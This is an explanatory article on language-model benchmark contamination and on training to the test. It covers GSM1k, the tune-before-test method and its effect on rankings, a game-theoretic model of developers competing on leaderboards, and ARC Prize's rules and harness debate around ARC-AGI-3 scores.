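Another approach is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, GSM1k, which was built to match GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems from OpenAI. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, working from three GSM8k examples at a time. Each problem had to take a given number of steps. Other people then solved the problems independently, and the researchers discarded those where the answers disagreed. They then selected problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 of the initial 2,108.

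The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether they were. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models that predated GSM8k did about equally well on both tests.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap across almost all their versions, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or none. Even the affected models had real ability, as Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

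Zhang and colleagues then checked whether contamination explained the gaps by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k's test problems. Models with larger gaps tended to assign the text a higher probability, but there were clear exceptions. One Mistral-based maths model had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their training data included a few GSM8k problems. The gaps may also have arisen because developers trained on similar problems or picked the version of a model that did best on the benchmark.

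Without checks like those for GSM1k, a lower score on the new test may only mean that the new test differs from the old one. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that image-recognition models scored 3% to 15% lower on a remade version of the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 11% to 14% lower on a remade ImageNet. Differences between the old and new images accounted for most of the drop.

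A more recent comparison, MaxxBench, alters existing tasks instead of writing new ones. It changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. Original tasks limit contamination from older code, but developers can still tune a model for a benchmark once they know what it contains.

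### Gemini and the colour code

Sometimes a model's reasoning shows familiarity with a benchmark without reproducing any of it. In ARC-AGI's earlier puzzles, each grid cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and language models usually receive as digits. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC-AGI, but Gemini's reasoning used the benchmark's colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

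*ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model's training. It is hard to see how else Gemini could have matched the digits to the right colours. But the public puzzles use the same colour code, so the model could have learned it without seeing any private test items. Knowing that 3 is green also isn't enough to solve a puzzle. The evidence shows that the model was familiar with the format, and *ARC Prize 2025* concedes that the foundation can't tell whether this was accidental or deliberate, or how much it helped.

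### Why a private set is not enough

A held-out set stops a model from memorising the answers, but its items usually come from the same source as the public examples. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could exploit this. They have a model invent and solve more puzzles of the same kind, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. This can produce millions of puzzles.

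Suppose each of the university's maths problems follows one of 300 patterns, such as two trains approaching each other or a shop giving a discount. A developer who generates 50,000 lookalikes has about 167 for each pattern. Even if the university keeps the 1,000 test problems secret, the model will have practised every one of them with different names and numbers.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested this on MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions, using worked answers from a stronger model. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as on the first half. For the other half, the training data contained only similar questions, as it does for a private test set when developers train on the public examples.

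They also tested less exposure, based on how often they had found duplicates in real training data. They mixed 500 reworded questions into 10,000 training examples and compared three models trained on this mix with versions trained without the questions. The exposed models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half they had not been trained on, though part of Olmo 3's lead came from a drop in the unexposed version's score.

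Lookalikes do not always help in this way. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles brought almost no gain, and one version lowered the score. The MBPP lookalikes also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. With the MuSR lookalikes, accuracy on a related detective-story test stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored near chance on that test from the start, so the result shows little.

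The 2025 ARC Prize competition is a less controlled example. The winning team relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and scored 24% on a fully private set, ahead of the runner-up's 16.5%. The winning system also retrained itself during the test, so the synthetic puzzles may not fully explain its result.

*ARC-AGI-3* recommends making private items different in kind from anything public, while GSM1k's new problems were meant to be indistinguishable from the old ones. A closely matched test can reveal memorised answers, but training on similar problems may raise the score on both versions. Testing on less similar problems can reveal such narrow tuning, though a low score may mean only that the test was harder.

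### Rules against exposure

Benchmark operators therefore combine several measures. For ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation has one set of 120 puzzles that it calls semi-private, because it has sent them to companies' models over the internet, and another 120 that it keeps fully private. Zhang and colleagues also had to send GSM1k to companies to test their models, so they held back some extra problems in case the rest leaked. They promised to publish everything by June 2025.

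New questions and cutoff dates protect against old leaks, but both need renewing with each generation of models. Password protection keeps questions out of web crawls, and cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up the answers. Submission limits, like SuperGLUE's, make it harder to fit a system to a hidden test set by trial and error.

None of this prevents training on lookalikes. Preventing that takes a rule about the training data, such as one Metaculus forecasting question's cap on the number of past exams a system may have trained on. Outsiders can look for indirect signs, such as a gain on one benchmark that does not show up on related ones, but checking compliance usually requires disclosure from the developer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for routine reports on how developers removed test items, and Spiesberger and colleagues want developers to report how many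 semantic duplicates they found.

Disclosing training data can put honest developers at a disadvantage. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the ZebraLogic copies only because the Olmo team had published its data. They warn against concluding that Olmo is more contaminated than models whose data nobody can inspect.

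## What happens to the rankings when every model gets the same tuning?

Disclosure would matter less if benchmark operators fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it. This method is called tune-before-test, or train-before-test in some papers. A developer who has already trained a model on similar tasks should gain little advantage, because every other model now receives similar training too. The proposal comes from Moritz Hardt's research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen.

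### Newer and older models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much unequal preparation distorts comparisons between models. They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on the MMLU exam and the GSM8K maths problems. Hugging Face's leaderboard listed all of them as "pretrained", and none of the developers' technical reports mentioned fine-tuning.

The researchers split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it. From about that time, developers' reports begin to mention practices such as mixing instruction data into pretraining. Moving the date by a few months did not change the findings. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they estimated the amount of computation that went into pretraining each one, and then fitted this equation to the scores:

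A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The constant r is the accuracy of random guessing. Models do no better than that until log C reaches the threshold c. After that, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. The full equation also has a term for random noise.

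Before tuning, newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, with three passes over the same data. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems from two existing collections for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by 0.5 points on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the tuning, and some went from guessing to a respectable score. The newer ones gained little, as one would expect if they had already had similar training.

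Tuning removed the gap between older and newer models, but models with more compute still scored higher, so tuning had not simply pushed every model to the same ceiling. The equation now explained 99% of the variation in scores on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K.

The same tuning also changed the ranking of model families. Before tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and no Pythia model beat random guessing. Qwen's pretraining had included instruction data, while Pythia's probably contained very little. After tuning, all three families scored about the same for a given amount of compute.

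By this measure, much of the apparent progress since November 2023 came from practice on the test tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the best accuracy available at each level of compute before and after that date. Giving every model the same tuning shrank the improvement to between a fifth and a sixth of its original size. It is also fair to compare models by what they cost to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights roughly matches Llama 2 with 70 billion after a similar amount of pretraining compute, and the smaller model costs much less to run.

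### Recreating the gap

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that training on the task caused the gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the gap using only older models. They kept an untuned copy of each model and fine-tuned a second copy of the larger ones on the task data. The tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers then tuned both groups further, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. This shows that tuning can create a gap about as large as the one between newer and older models, and that giving both groups the same further tuning can remove a gap known to come from tuning.

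A second experiment changed the question format of two benchmarks. ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, and HellaSwag tests common sense. The tester normally computes how probable the model finds each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark in this form. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's style, with four labelled options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Tuning every model on the multiple-choice data for MMLU made both leads insignificant again.

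Conversely, when the researchers removed the answer options from MMLU, the newer models' lead disappeared. This is good evidence against contamination as the main cause, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done well in either format. It also means that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more than the older ones.

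The same effect may explain some cases of "emergence", in which small models only guess at a task and larger ones suddenly start to improve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tuned the older models on multiple-choice questions and tested them at intervals. Without tuning, models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, that threshold fell to about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 410M. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of pretraining compute explained 63% of the variation before tuning and 95% after. Other researchers had suggested that emergence results from scoring answers as right or wrong, but a smoother scoring rule did not remove the jump on MMLU. At least part of the sudden improvement seems to come from models learning to handle the multiple-choice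 format.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and GSM8K has long been too easy for today's best models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results on five harder benchmarks and with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models from the same period. The study shows that practice can account for a large difference between generations of models, but not how much of the progress since then it accounts for.

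### Do different benchmarks agree?

If unequal practice distorts scores, it should also make benchmarks rank the same models differently, because each developer will have prepared more for some benchmarks than for others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. (This is Guanhua Zhang, not the Zhang who led the work on GSM1k.) The models came from six families and had at most 14 billion weights. The benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, maths and medicine.

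The researchers first ranked the models on each benchmark as released. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of every model on each benchmark's own training data, which gave 1,464 tuned models, and ranked those. To save memory, they trained a small set of added weights instead of changing all the existing ones.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two benchmarks order every possible pair of models (1,830 pairs for 61 models). Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

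Equal tuning raised the average tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before tuning and 88% after, so tuning halved the number of disagreements. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau between the two maths benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, had hardly agreed with the others, but its average tau with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

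Zhang and colleagues also looked for common factors behind the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first factor accounted for 70% of the variation before tuning and 86% after it. Models with more pretraining compute scored higher on this factor. For the Qwen models alone, the first factor's share rose from 74% to 93%.

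Other researchers had interpreted the first factor as general capability and the smaller ones as specific abilities, such as coding or reasoning. The new result suggests that some of those specific abilities were really differences in how much the models had practiced for the tests. It also complicates the inference argument against tuned scores. In the worked example with 1,000 systems, tuning made a pass almost worthless as evidence of general capability. Tuning makes a comparison unreliable when it is unequal or when it makes everyone pass. In this study, all the models had the same final preparation and the stronger ones still scored higher, so the scores reflected general capability more clearly than before.

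Fine-tuning might have created the agreement artificially, for instance by making all the models more alike. To check, before fine-tuning the models, the researchers measured how well each one predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. For base models, the ranking on this test agreed well with the benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, which the researchers attributed to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting ordinary text. So for base models at least, tuning seems to have revealed a ranking that already existed.

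The size of the effect may depend on the selection of models and benchmarks. The largest model had 200 times as many weights as the smallest, a difference that a good test should easily detect. Rankings would probably agree less for models of similar strength, such as the leading companies' latest. The researchers also dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with tuning, which may have made the method look more reliable than it is. They dropped a sixth benchmark because its untuned ranking ran opposite to almost all the others, and this, if anything, made the untuned results look better. Most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the study provides little evidence about long tasks such as repairing software.

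### A contest between two developers

Tune-before-test might also change how developers behave. Chen and colleagues analyse a leaderboard as a game in which the operator first announces how much tuning every model will get, possibly none. The developers then decide at the same time how much extra preparation to do. They know how capable each other's models are, but the operator does not.

Chen and colleagues write a model's score as v(θ, e), where θ is the model's general capability and e is the total benchmark-specific training it has received from its developer and the operator. Each developer pays for its own extra training and receives a reward that depends only on its rank. They assume that a more capable model scores higher with the same training, that additional training has diminishing returns, and that catching up does not get easier for a weaker model as the target score rises.

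Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, compete on the university's maths benchmark, with invented numbers. With unlimited practice, Ash's model would score 80% and Birch's 78%. After e thousand practice problems, each model scores 20/(1 + e) points below its limit, so with no practice Ash's model would score 60% and Birch's 58%. A thousand practice problems cost $10,000, and first place is worth $50,000 more than second.

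Birch's developer can overtake Ash by spending about $1,100 on just over 111 problems. Ash's developer then buys a few problems to retake the lead, and Birch's developer responds. Birch's developer will never spend more than $50,000, which would bring Birch's score to about 74.7%. If Ash's developer spends slightly more than $27,500, Birch can't catch up within that limit, so its developer does best to spend nothing. Ash's developer is then wasting its money and does best to stop as well, which lets Birch overtake Ash again for $1,100. Whatever the two developers spend, at least one could do better by changing its spending.

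Now suppose that the university tunes both models on the same problems before the test.

| Practice problems given to both models | Ash's score | Birch's score | Extra problems Birch needs to overtake | Cost to Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 58.0% | 111 | $1,100 |
| 2,000 | 73.3% | 71.3% | 1,286 | $12,900 |
| 4,000 | 76.0% | 74.0% | 5,000 | $50,000 |
| 9,000 | 78.0% | 76.0% | No number is enough | – |

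Ash leads by two points in every row, but the lead gets more expensive to overcome as tuning increases, because each additional problem helps less. Once both models have been tuned on 4,000 problems, Birch's developer would have to spend at least as much as first place is worth to overtake Ash. It therefore does no more tuning, Ash's developer has no reason to do more either, and Ash, the better model, comes first.

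Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. In any Nash equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own effort, no developer does any extra preparation and the models rank in order of capability. Such an equilibrium exists only if, for every two neighbours in the ranking, the effort the lower one would need to overtake is at least as great as its gain from doing so. More tuning by the operator never reduces the effort needed to overtake, so enough of it can make the ranking stable as long as the capabilities differ.

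The abstract's claim that current benchmarks have no equilibrium is unqualified, but the theorem establishes this only when a higher rank is worth more than the effort needed to reach it. That is likely when models have nearly equal scores and the top places attract most of the attention. The proof also doesn't cover developers who choose their effort at random, noise in the scores, uncertainty about rivals, or the repeated submissions that developers make in practice.

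In a case study, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and used size as a stand-in for capability. With no common tuning, a model needed only 18 extra training steps, of eight examples each, to overtake the one above it. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, even the easiest overtake in the ranking took 384,668 extra steps.

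The figure of 384,668 steps, or about three million examples, is extrapolated from curves fitted to much shorter training runs, and small changes to the curves could alter it a great deal. We can be more confident that catching up gets much harder once every model has had some tuning. Chen and colleagues also estimate that if a higher rank were worth 1,000 training steps, tuning every model for about four steps would be enough to deter the most tempting move. That estimate ignores an unknown constant in their formula, so it is only a rough guide.

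### Keeping the test unpredictable

Tune-before-test makes extra practice for a known benchmark pointless. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues instead propose making narrow practice risky by not telling developers which tasks their models will face. They worry less about ranking order than about neglected abilities. For example, a developer who knows a leaderboard tests only maths and law has little reason to improve its model's Swahili, even if many people need it.

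In their simplest scheme, the evaluator holds a private set of tasks, draws one at random and publishes the model's score on it. A task can be a whole benchmark. The developer doesn't know what the set contains, so its best strategy is to do well on every task that might come up, giving more weight to those it thinks are more likely. It may even prepare for tasks the evaluator has never thought of, if it believes they might be in the set. With a fixed, published set, the developer has no such reason to prepare for tasks outside it.

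The scheme depends on what developers believe. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' real importance. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. If scores also run from 0 to 1, the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator has only maths and law tasks can specialise just as before.

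Drawing a single task also gives a very noisy score. Drawing more tasks reduces the noise but reveals more of the private set each round. Truong and colleagues simulated this with eight skills estimated from results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and an evaluator that knew of only four. When the evaluator always drew from the same set, the developer gradually learned what to expect and specialised. When the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps in its coverage, the harm from specialisation rose at first and then declined. The simulation involved no real developers, and filling gaps is slow. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

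A random hidden test needs neither training data nor access to a model's weights, so it can cover models that companies offer only over the internet. But the public has to trust scores on tasks it can't inspect. The two methods could be used together, though developers do best by doing nothing special for the benchmark under tune-before-test and by preparing for as much as possible under random testing.

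### Equal tuning or exclusion?

An operator who gives every model the same tuning doesn't need to know how developers trained them, whereas one who wants to exclude tuned systems has to identify them. A ban on fine-tuned entries would have missed the newer models in the 56-model study, which all counted as pretrained. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can effectively detect, forbid or discourage training on the test task. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban the practice, and it became a normal part of athletes' preparation.

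However, equal tuning does not fix contamination. If a developer has trained a model on the university's 1,000 test problems, tuning every model on 4,000 other problems will help the others catch up in skill, but the contaminated model will probably still have memorized many of the answers, so the operator still needs a held-out set.

More fundamentally, the two approaches measure different things. Tune-before-test turns every entrant into a task-tuned system, much as in the days of GLUE, except that the operator now chooses the tuning and applies the same tuning to every model. Zhang and colleagues say that it measures a model's "potential", meaning how well the model can do after adaptation. Potential matters to a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records. Somebody who asks a chat assistant a question uses the model as released, so an out-of-the-box score is more useful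 to them, even if it partly reflects practice.

Both the earlier and published versions of the paper by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) conclude that operators should measure potential alongside direct evaluation. The earlier version recommended making the method "a default component" of benchmarking, whereas the published abstract calls it "a complementary lens".

Giving every model the same tuning is also hard in practice. Tuning needs training data, which many recent benchmarks don't supply, and an operator who publishes some also shows developers what to imitate. It also requires access to the weights, or at least a company that lets outsiders fine-tune its model. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for the lack of access, but an operator who wants to rank the leading models today still has to work with what they allow. The method also takes more computation per benchmark.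 Trying three training speeds for each combination of model and benchmark meant at least 4,392 training runs, though an operator may need fewer benchmarks if their rankings agree.

It is also unclear whether one tuning recipe is fair to every model. The 61 models included none of the later ones that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Training such a model on short answers could make it worse, and the ranking would then partly reflect how much the tuning harmed each model. Safety testers, who fine-tune models to find the limits of their capabilities, can choose the best method for each model, but a leaderboard that did so would no longer give every model the same preparation.

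Tune-before-test is least suitable for measuring how well a system handles new kinds of problems. If the university wanted to know whether a model could work out an unfamiliar kind of problem, tuning it on 4,000 examples would make that kind familiar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may make it harder to distinguish a model's ability to generalise from its capacity to adapt during the evaluation. Equal practice also meets only part of Chollet's standard for a fair comparison, because a few thousand shared examples cannot make up for unequal pretraining or for months of preparation by one developer. A benchmark that depends on novelty therefore has to exclude prepared systems from its main ranking or list them separately.

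## How does the ARC Prize keep tuned systems off its main leaderboard?

The ARC-AGI benchmarks depend on their tasks being new to the systems tested. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) leaves some systems tuned for the benchmarks out of its official rankings and shows others under a separate label. Its rules have changed a good deal since December 2024, when a model that OpenAI had trained on the benchmark's practice puzzles took the top place on its public leaderboard.

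### The o3-preview result

The model was an early version of OpenAI's o3, now known as o3-preview. ARC Prize tested it on 100 semi-private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3-preview scored 75.7% with six samples, or separate attempts, per puzzle. With 1,024 samples and about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. Only the six-sample run stayed within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. The 1,024-sample run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, at prices ARC Prize updated a year later.

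ARC Prize called the model "tuned" because OpenAI had disclosed training it on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. An OpenAI employee replied that the model was fully general, that the puzzles were a tiny part of its training data, and that OpenAI had not fine-tuned the final version further for this kind of task. OpenAI had broken no rule, since ARC Prize published the training set for developers to train on.

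Both descriptions can be true, since a model with very broad training can also have practised for one test. We can't tell how much the practice helped from its share of the training alone. In the MuSR experiment, a small proportion of reworded questions was enough to raise scores, though 300 puzzles were surely a much smaller share of o3-preview's training.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and said it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 41% on the same set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that run off the leaderboard.

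The drop from 75.7% to 53% can't be attributed to the 300 puzzles alone, because OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. It could process images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less computation available for each answer. The difference in computation could explain a good part of the drop, since o3-preview gained almost 12 points from extra computation with no change to its training. ARC Prize also thought the released o3 had probably seen some ARC-AGI material indirectly, because the puzzles are on public websites.

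To isolate the effect of tuning, OpenAI would have had to train two copies of o3-preview, one with the puzzles and one without, and let ARC Prize test both with the same amount of computation. In December 2024, ARC Prize noted that it had not yet tested a version that had not been trained on the puzzles, and the April release was not a substitute. So nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training on the puzzles raised the score.

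### Two kinds of overfitting

ARC Prize set out a stricter rule for ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the earlier puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels. For a level that a model completes, the score is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that a good but typical human tester needed and a is the number that the model took. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 therefore gets 1% for the level. A cap limits the credit for beating the human, later levels count for more than early ones, and the total is the average over all the games.

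*ARC-AGI-3* describes general intelligence as the ability to handle problems a system was not designed or trained for. It therefore rules out two kinds of preparation on the official leaderboard.

Task-specific overfitting means building an agent with knowledge of particular public games and then testing it on those same games. A developer can do this by training the model on the games or by writing knowledge of them into the harness. To show how easy this is, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves. ARC Prize never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard.

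Domain-specific overfitting occurs when a developer builds an agent to play ARC-AGI-3 games in general, including games the developer hasn't seen. Examples include training on invented games that resemble them, giving the agent a harness with strategies for this kind of game, and even hand-picking the harness's tools with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. A private test set offers little protection against this kind of overfitting.

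ARC Prize wants each model to be in the same position as a member of the public visiting its testing centre for the first time. It paid such people to play the games, and each game in the benchmark was solved completely on first sight by at least two of ten testers.

The benchmark's makeup follows from these rules. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The public games are meant to demonstrate the format. ARC Prize also built the private games around a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap, so that practice on the public ones would help less.

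### A harness that worked on one game and failed on another

ARC Prize supports its position on harnesses with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses, gave them three public games to work from, and tested the harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

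The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send its moves in the required format, so its failure without help had another cause. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from the second result that an engineered harness's performance on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones.

The two examples don't fully support that conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games available to the researchers, so taken at face value, the harness transferred almost perfectly to one unfamiliar game and not at all to another. ARC Prize found the same all-or-nothing pattern across the public set, which is a good reason not to trust a harness score from a few games. The pattern is weaker evidence that harnesses encode only what their designers already know, since a harness may also provide something useful in many games, such as better memory.

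At first, ARC Prize used no harness for official scores. Every model received no tools and the same short prompt, which told it that it was playing a game and should try to win. Whatever the model wrote in its reply was returned to it on the next turn. Under these conditions, Opus 4.6 led the semi-private leaderboard at release with a score of 0.50%.

### Who gets onto the leaderboard

ARC Prize now has a written testing policy for all its benchmarks. ARC Prize reserves the fully private set for its prize competition, in which entrants submit their code. Companies whose models it tests on the semi-private set must agree not to retain the items. ARC Prize accepts that some may leak anyway, which is partly why it plans to replace the benchmark about once a year.

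Scores on the semi-private set go on the Verified Leaderboard. To qualify, a company that sells access to its model must normally take in more than $10 million a month from it. A company of this size has many customers with different needs, and ARC Prize expects those customers to exert "commercial generalization pressure". They would leave if the company focused on puzzles and neglected everything else.

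Anybody else can submit to the Community Leaderboard, where ARC Prize gives entries a light review but doesn't check the scores by default. *ARC-AGI-3* warns against treating these scores as evidence of progress towards general intelligence. An exceptional entry can move to the Verified Leaderboard if its makers publish the whole solution, including the code around the model. ARC Prize then audits the code and runs it on the semi-private set.

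To check for task-specific overfitting, the ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The replay harness would fail this check because it would score 100% on the public games and close to 0% on the semi-private ones.

A system trained on lookalike puzzles could easily stay within the limit on the score gap, because it would do well on both sets. For example, OpenAI trained o3-preview on puzzles of the same kind, and the gap between its public and semi-private scores was within the ARC-AGI-1 limit in both runs, although the rule is for open-source entries and did not apply to it. In the cheaper run, it scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles and 75.7% on the semi-private ones, a gap of 7.1 points. In the expensive run, the gap was 4 points.

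For ARC-AGI-3, the permitted gap is also too wide to reveal much memorisation when scores are low. An agent that had memorised enough to score 14% on the public games could score zero on the rest and still pass. ARC Prize has also given conflicting accounts of which set is easier. Its policy describes the public games as harder, while the paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as easier. Some published scores fit the paper better. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones.

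The submission rules do not forbid open-source entries from using methods designed for ARC-AGI, so specially built systems can reach the Verified Leaderboard as long as outsiders can see how they work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists competition entries, such as the 2025 winner with its synthetic puzzles, in a separate category and describes them as purpose-built. ARC Prize relies on this label to keep readers from confusing these entries with general-purpose models.

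### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The rule against harnesses came under pressure in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which OpenAI found hard to reconcile with the model's results elsewhere. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the way ARC Prize's software handled the model's memory.

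A reasoning model writes out private reasoning before it gives an answer. ARC Prize's software deleted this reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from the record of its moves and its brief visible comments. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI changed two settings so that the software kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces). OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

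According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it used a standard set-up, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. But when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it ran the model with and without such settings and published both sets of results.

The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's model. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve the game and carries forward whatever notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own developer designed for managing long tasks. For Astra, these were the two that OpenAI had recommended in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

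| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered, and Astra did far better with no private reasoning than it did at the maximum setting in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This might be because a model that cannot reason privately has to put its thoughts in the visible reply, which the harness preserves.

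On the available evidence, the adapter used for the higher score is not itself a form of task tuning. It keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old text, which are useful in any long task, and neither function contains a hint about how to play a game. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can call them. They also bring the model closer to the human testers, who had no scratch pad but could remember their plans from one move to the next.

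Using these settings still slightly resembles tuning, because OpenAI drew attention to them after watching its model fail at ARC-AGI-3. A company that tries many settings and reports the best one is using the benchmark to choose, which is why the definition of domain-specific overfitting in *ARC-AGI-3* covers hand-picked tools. But OpenAI had already trained and sold its models with these two settings, so it had little to choose.

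Comparing scores across the two harnesses is a more serious problem. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, as it admits, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the older, minimal set-up, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the benchmark as saturated at 99.9%, whereas ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

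Neither score shows what OpenAI trained Astra on. The model has the same weights in both harnesses, so any training on similar games would have raised both scores.

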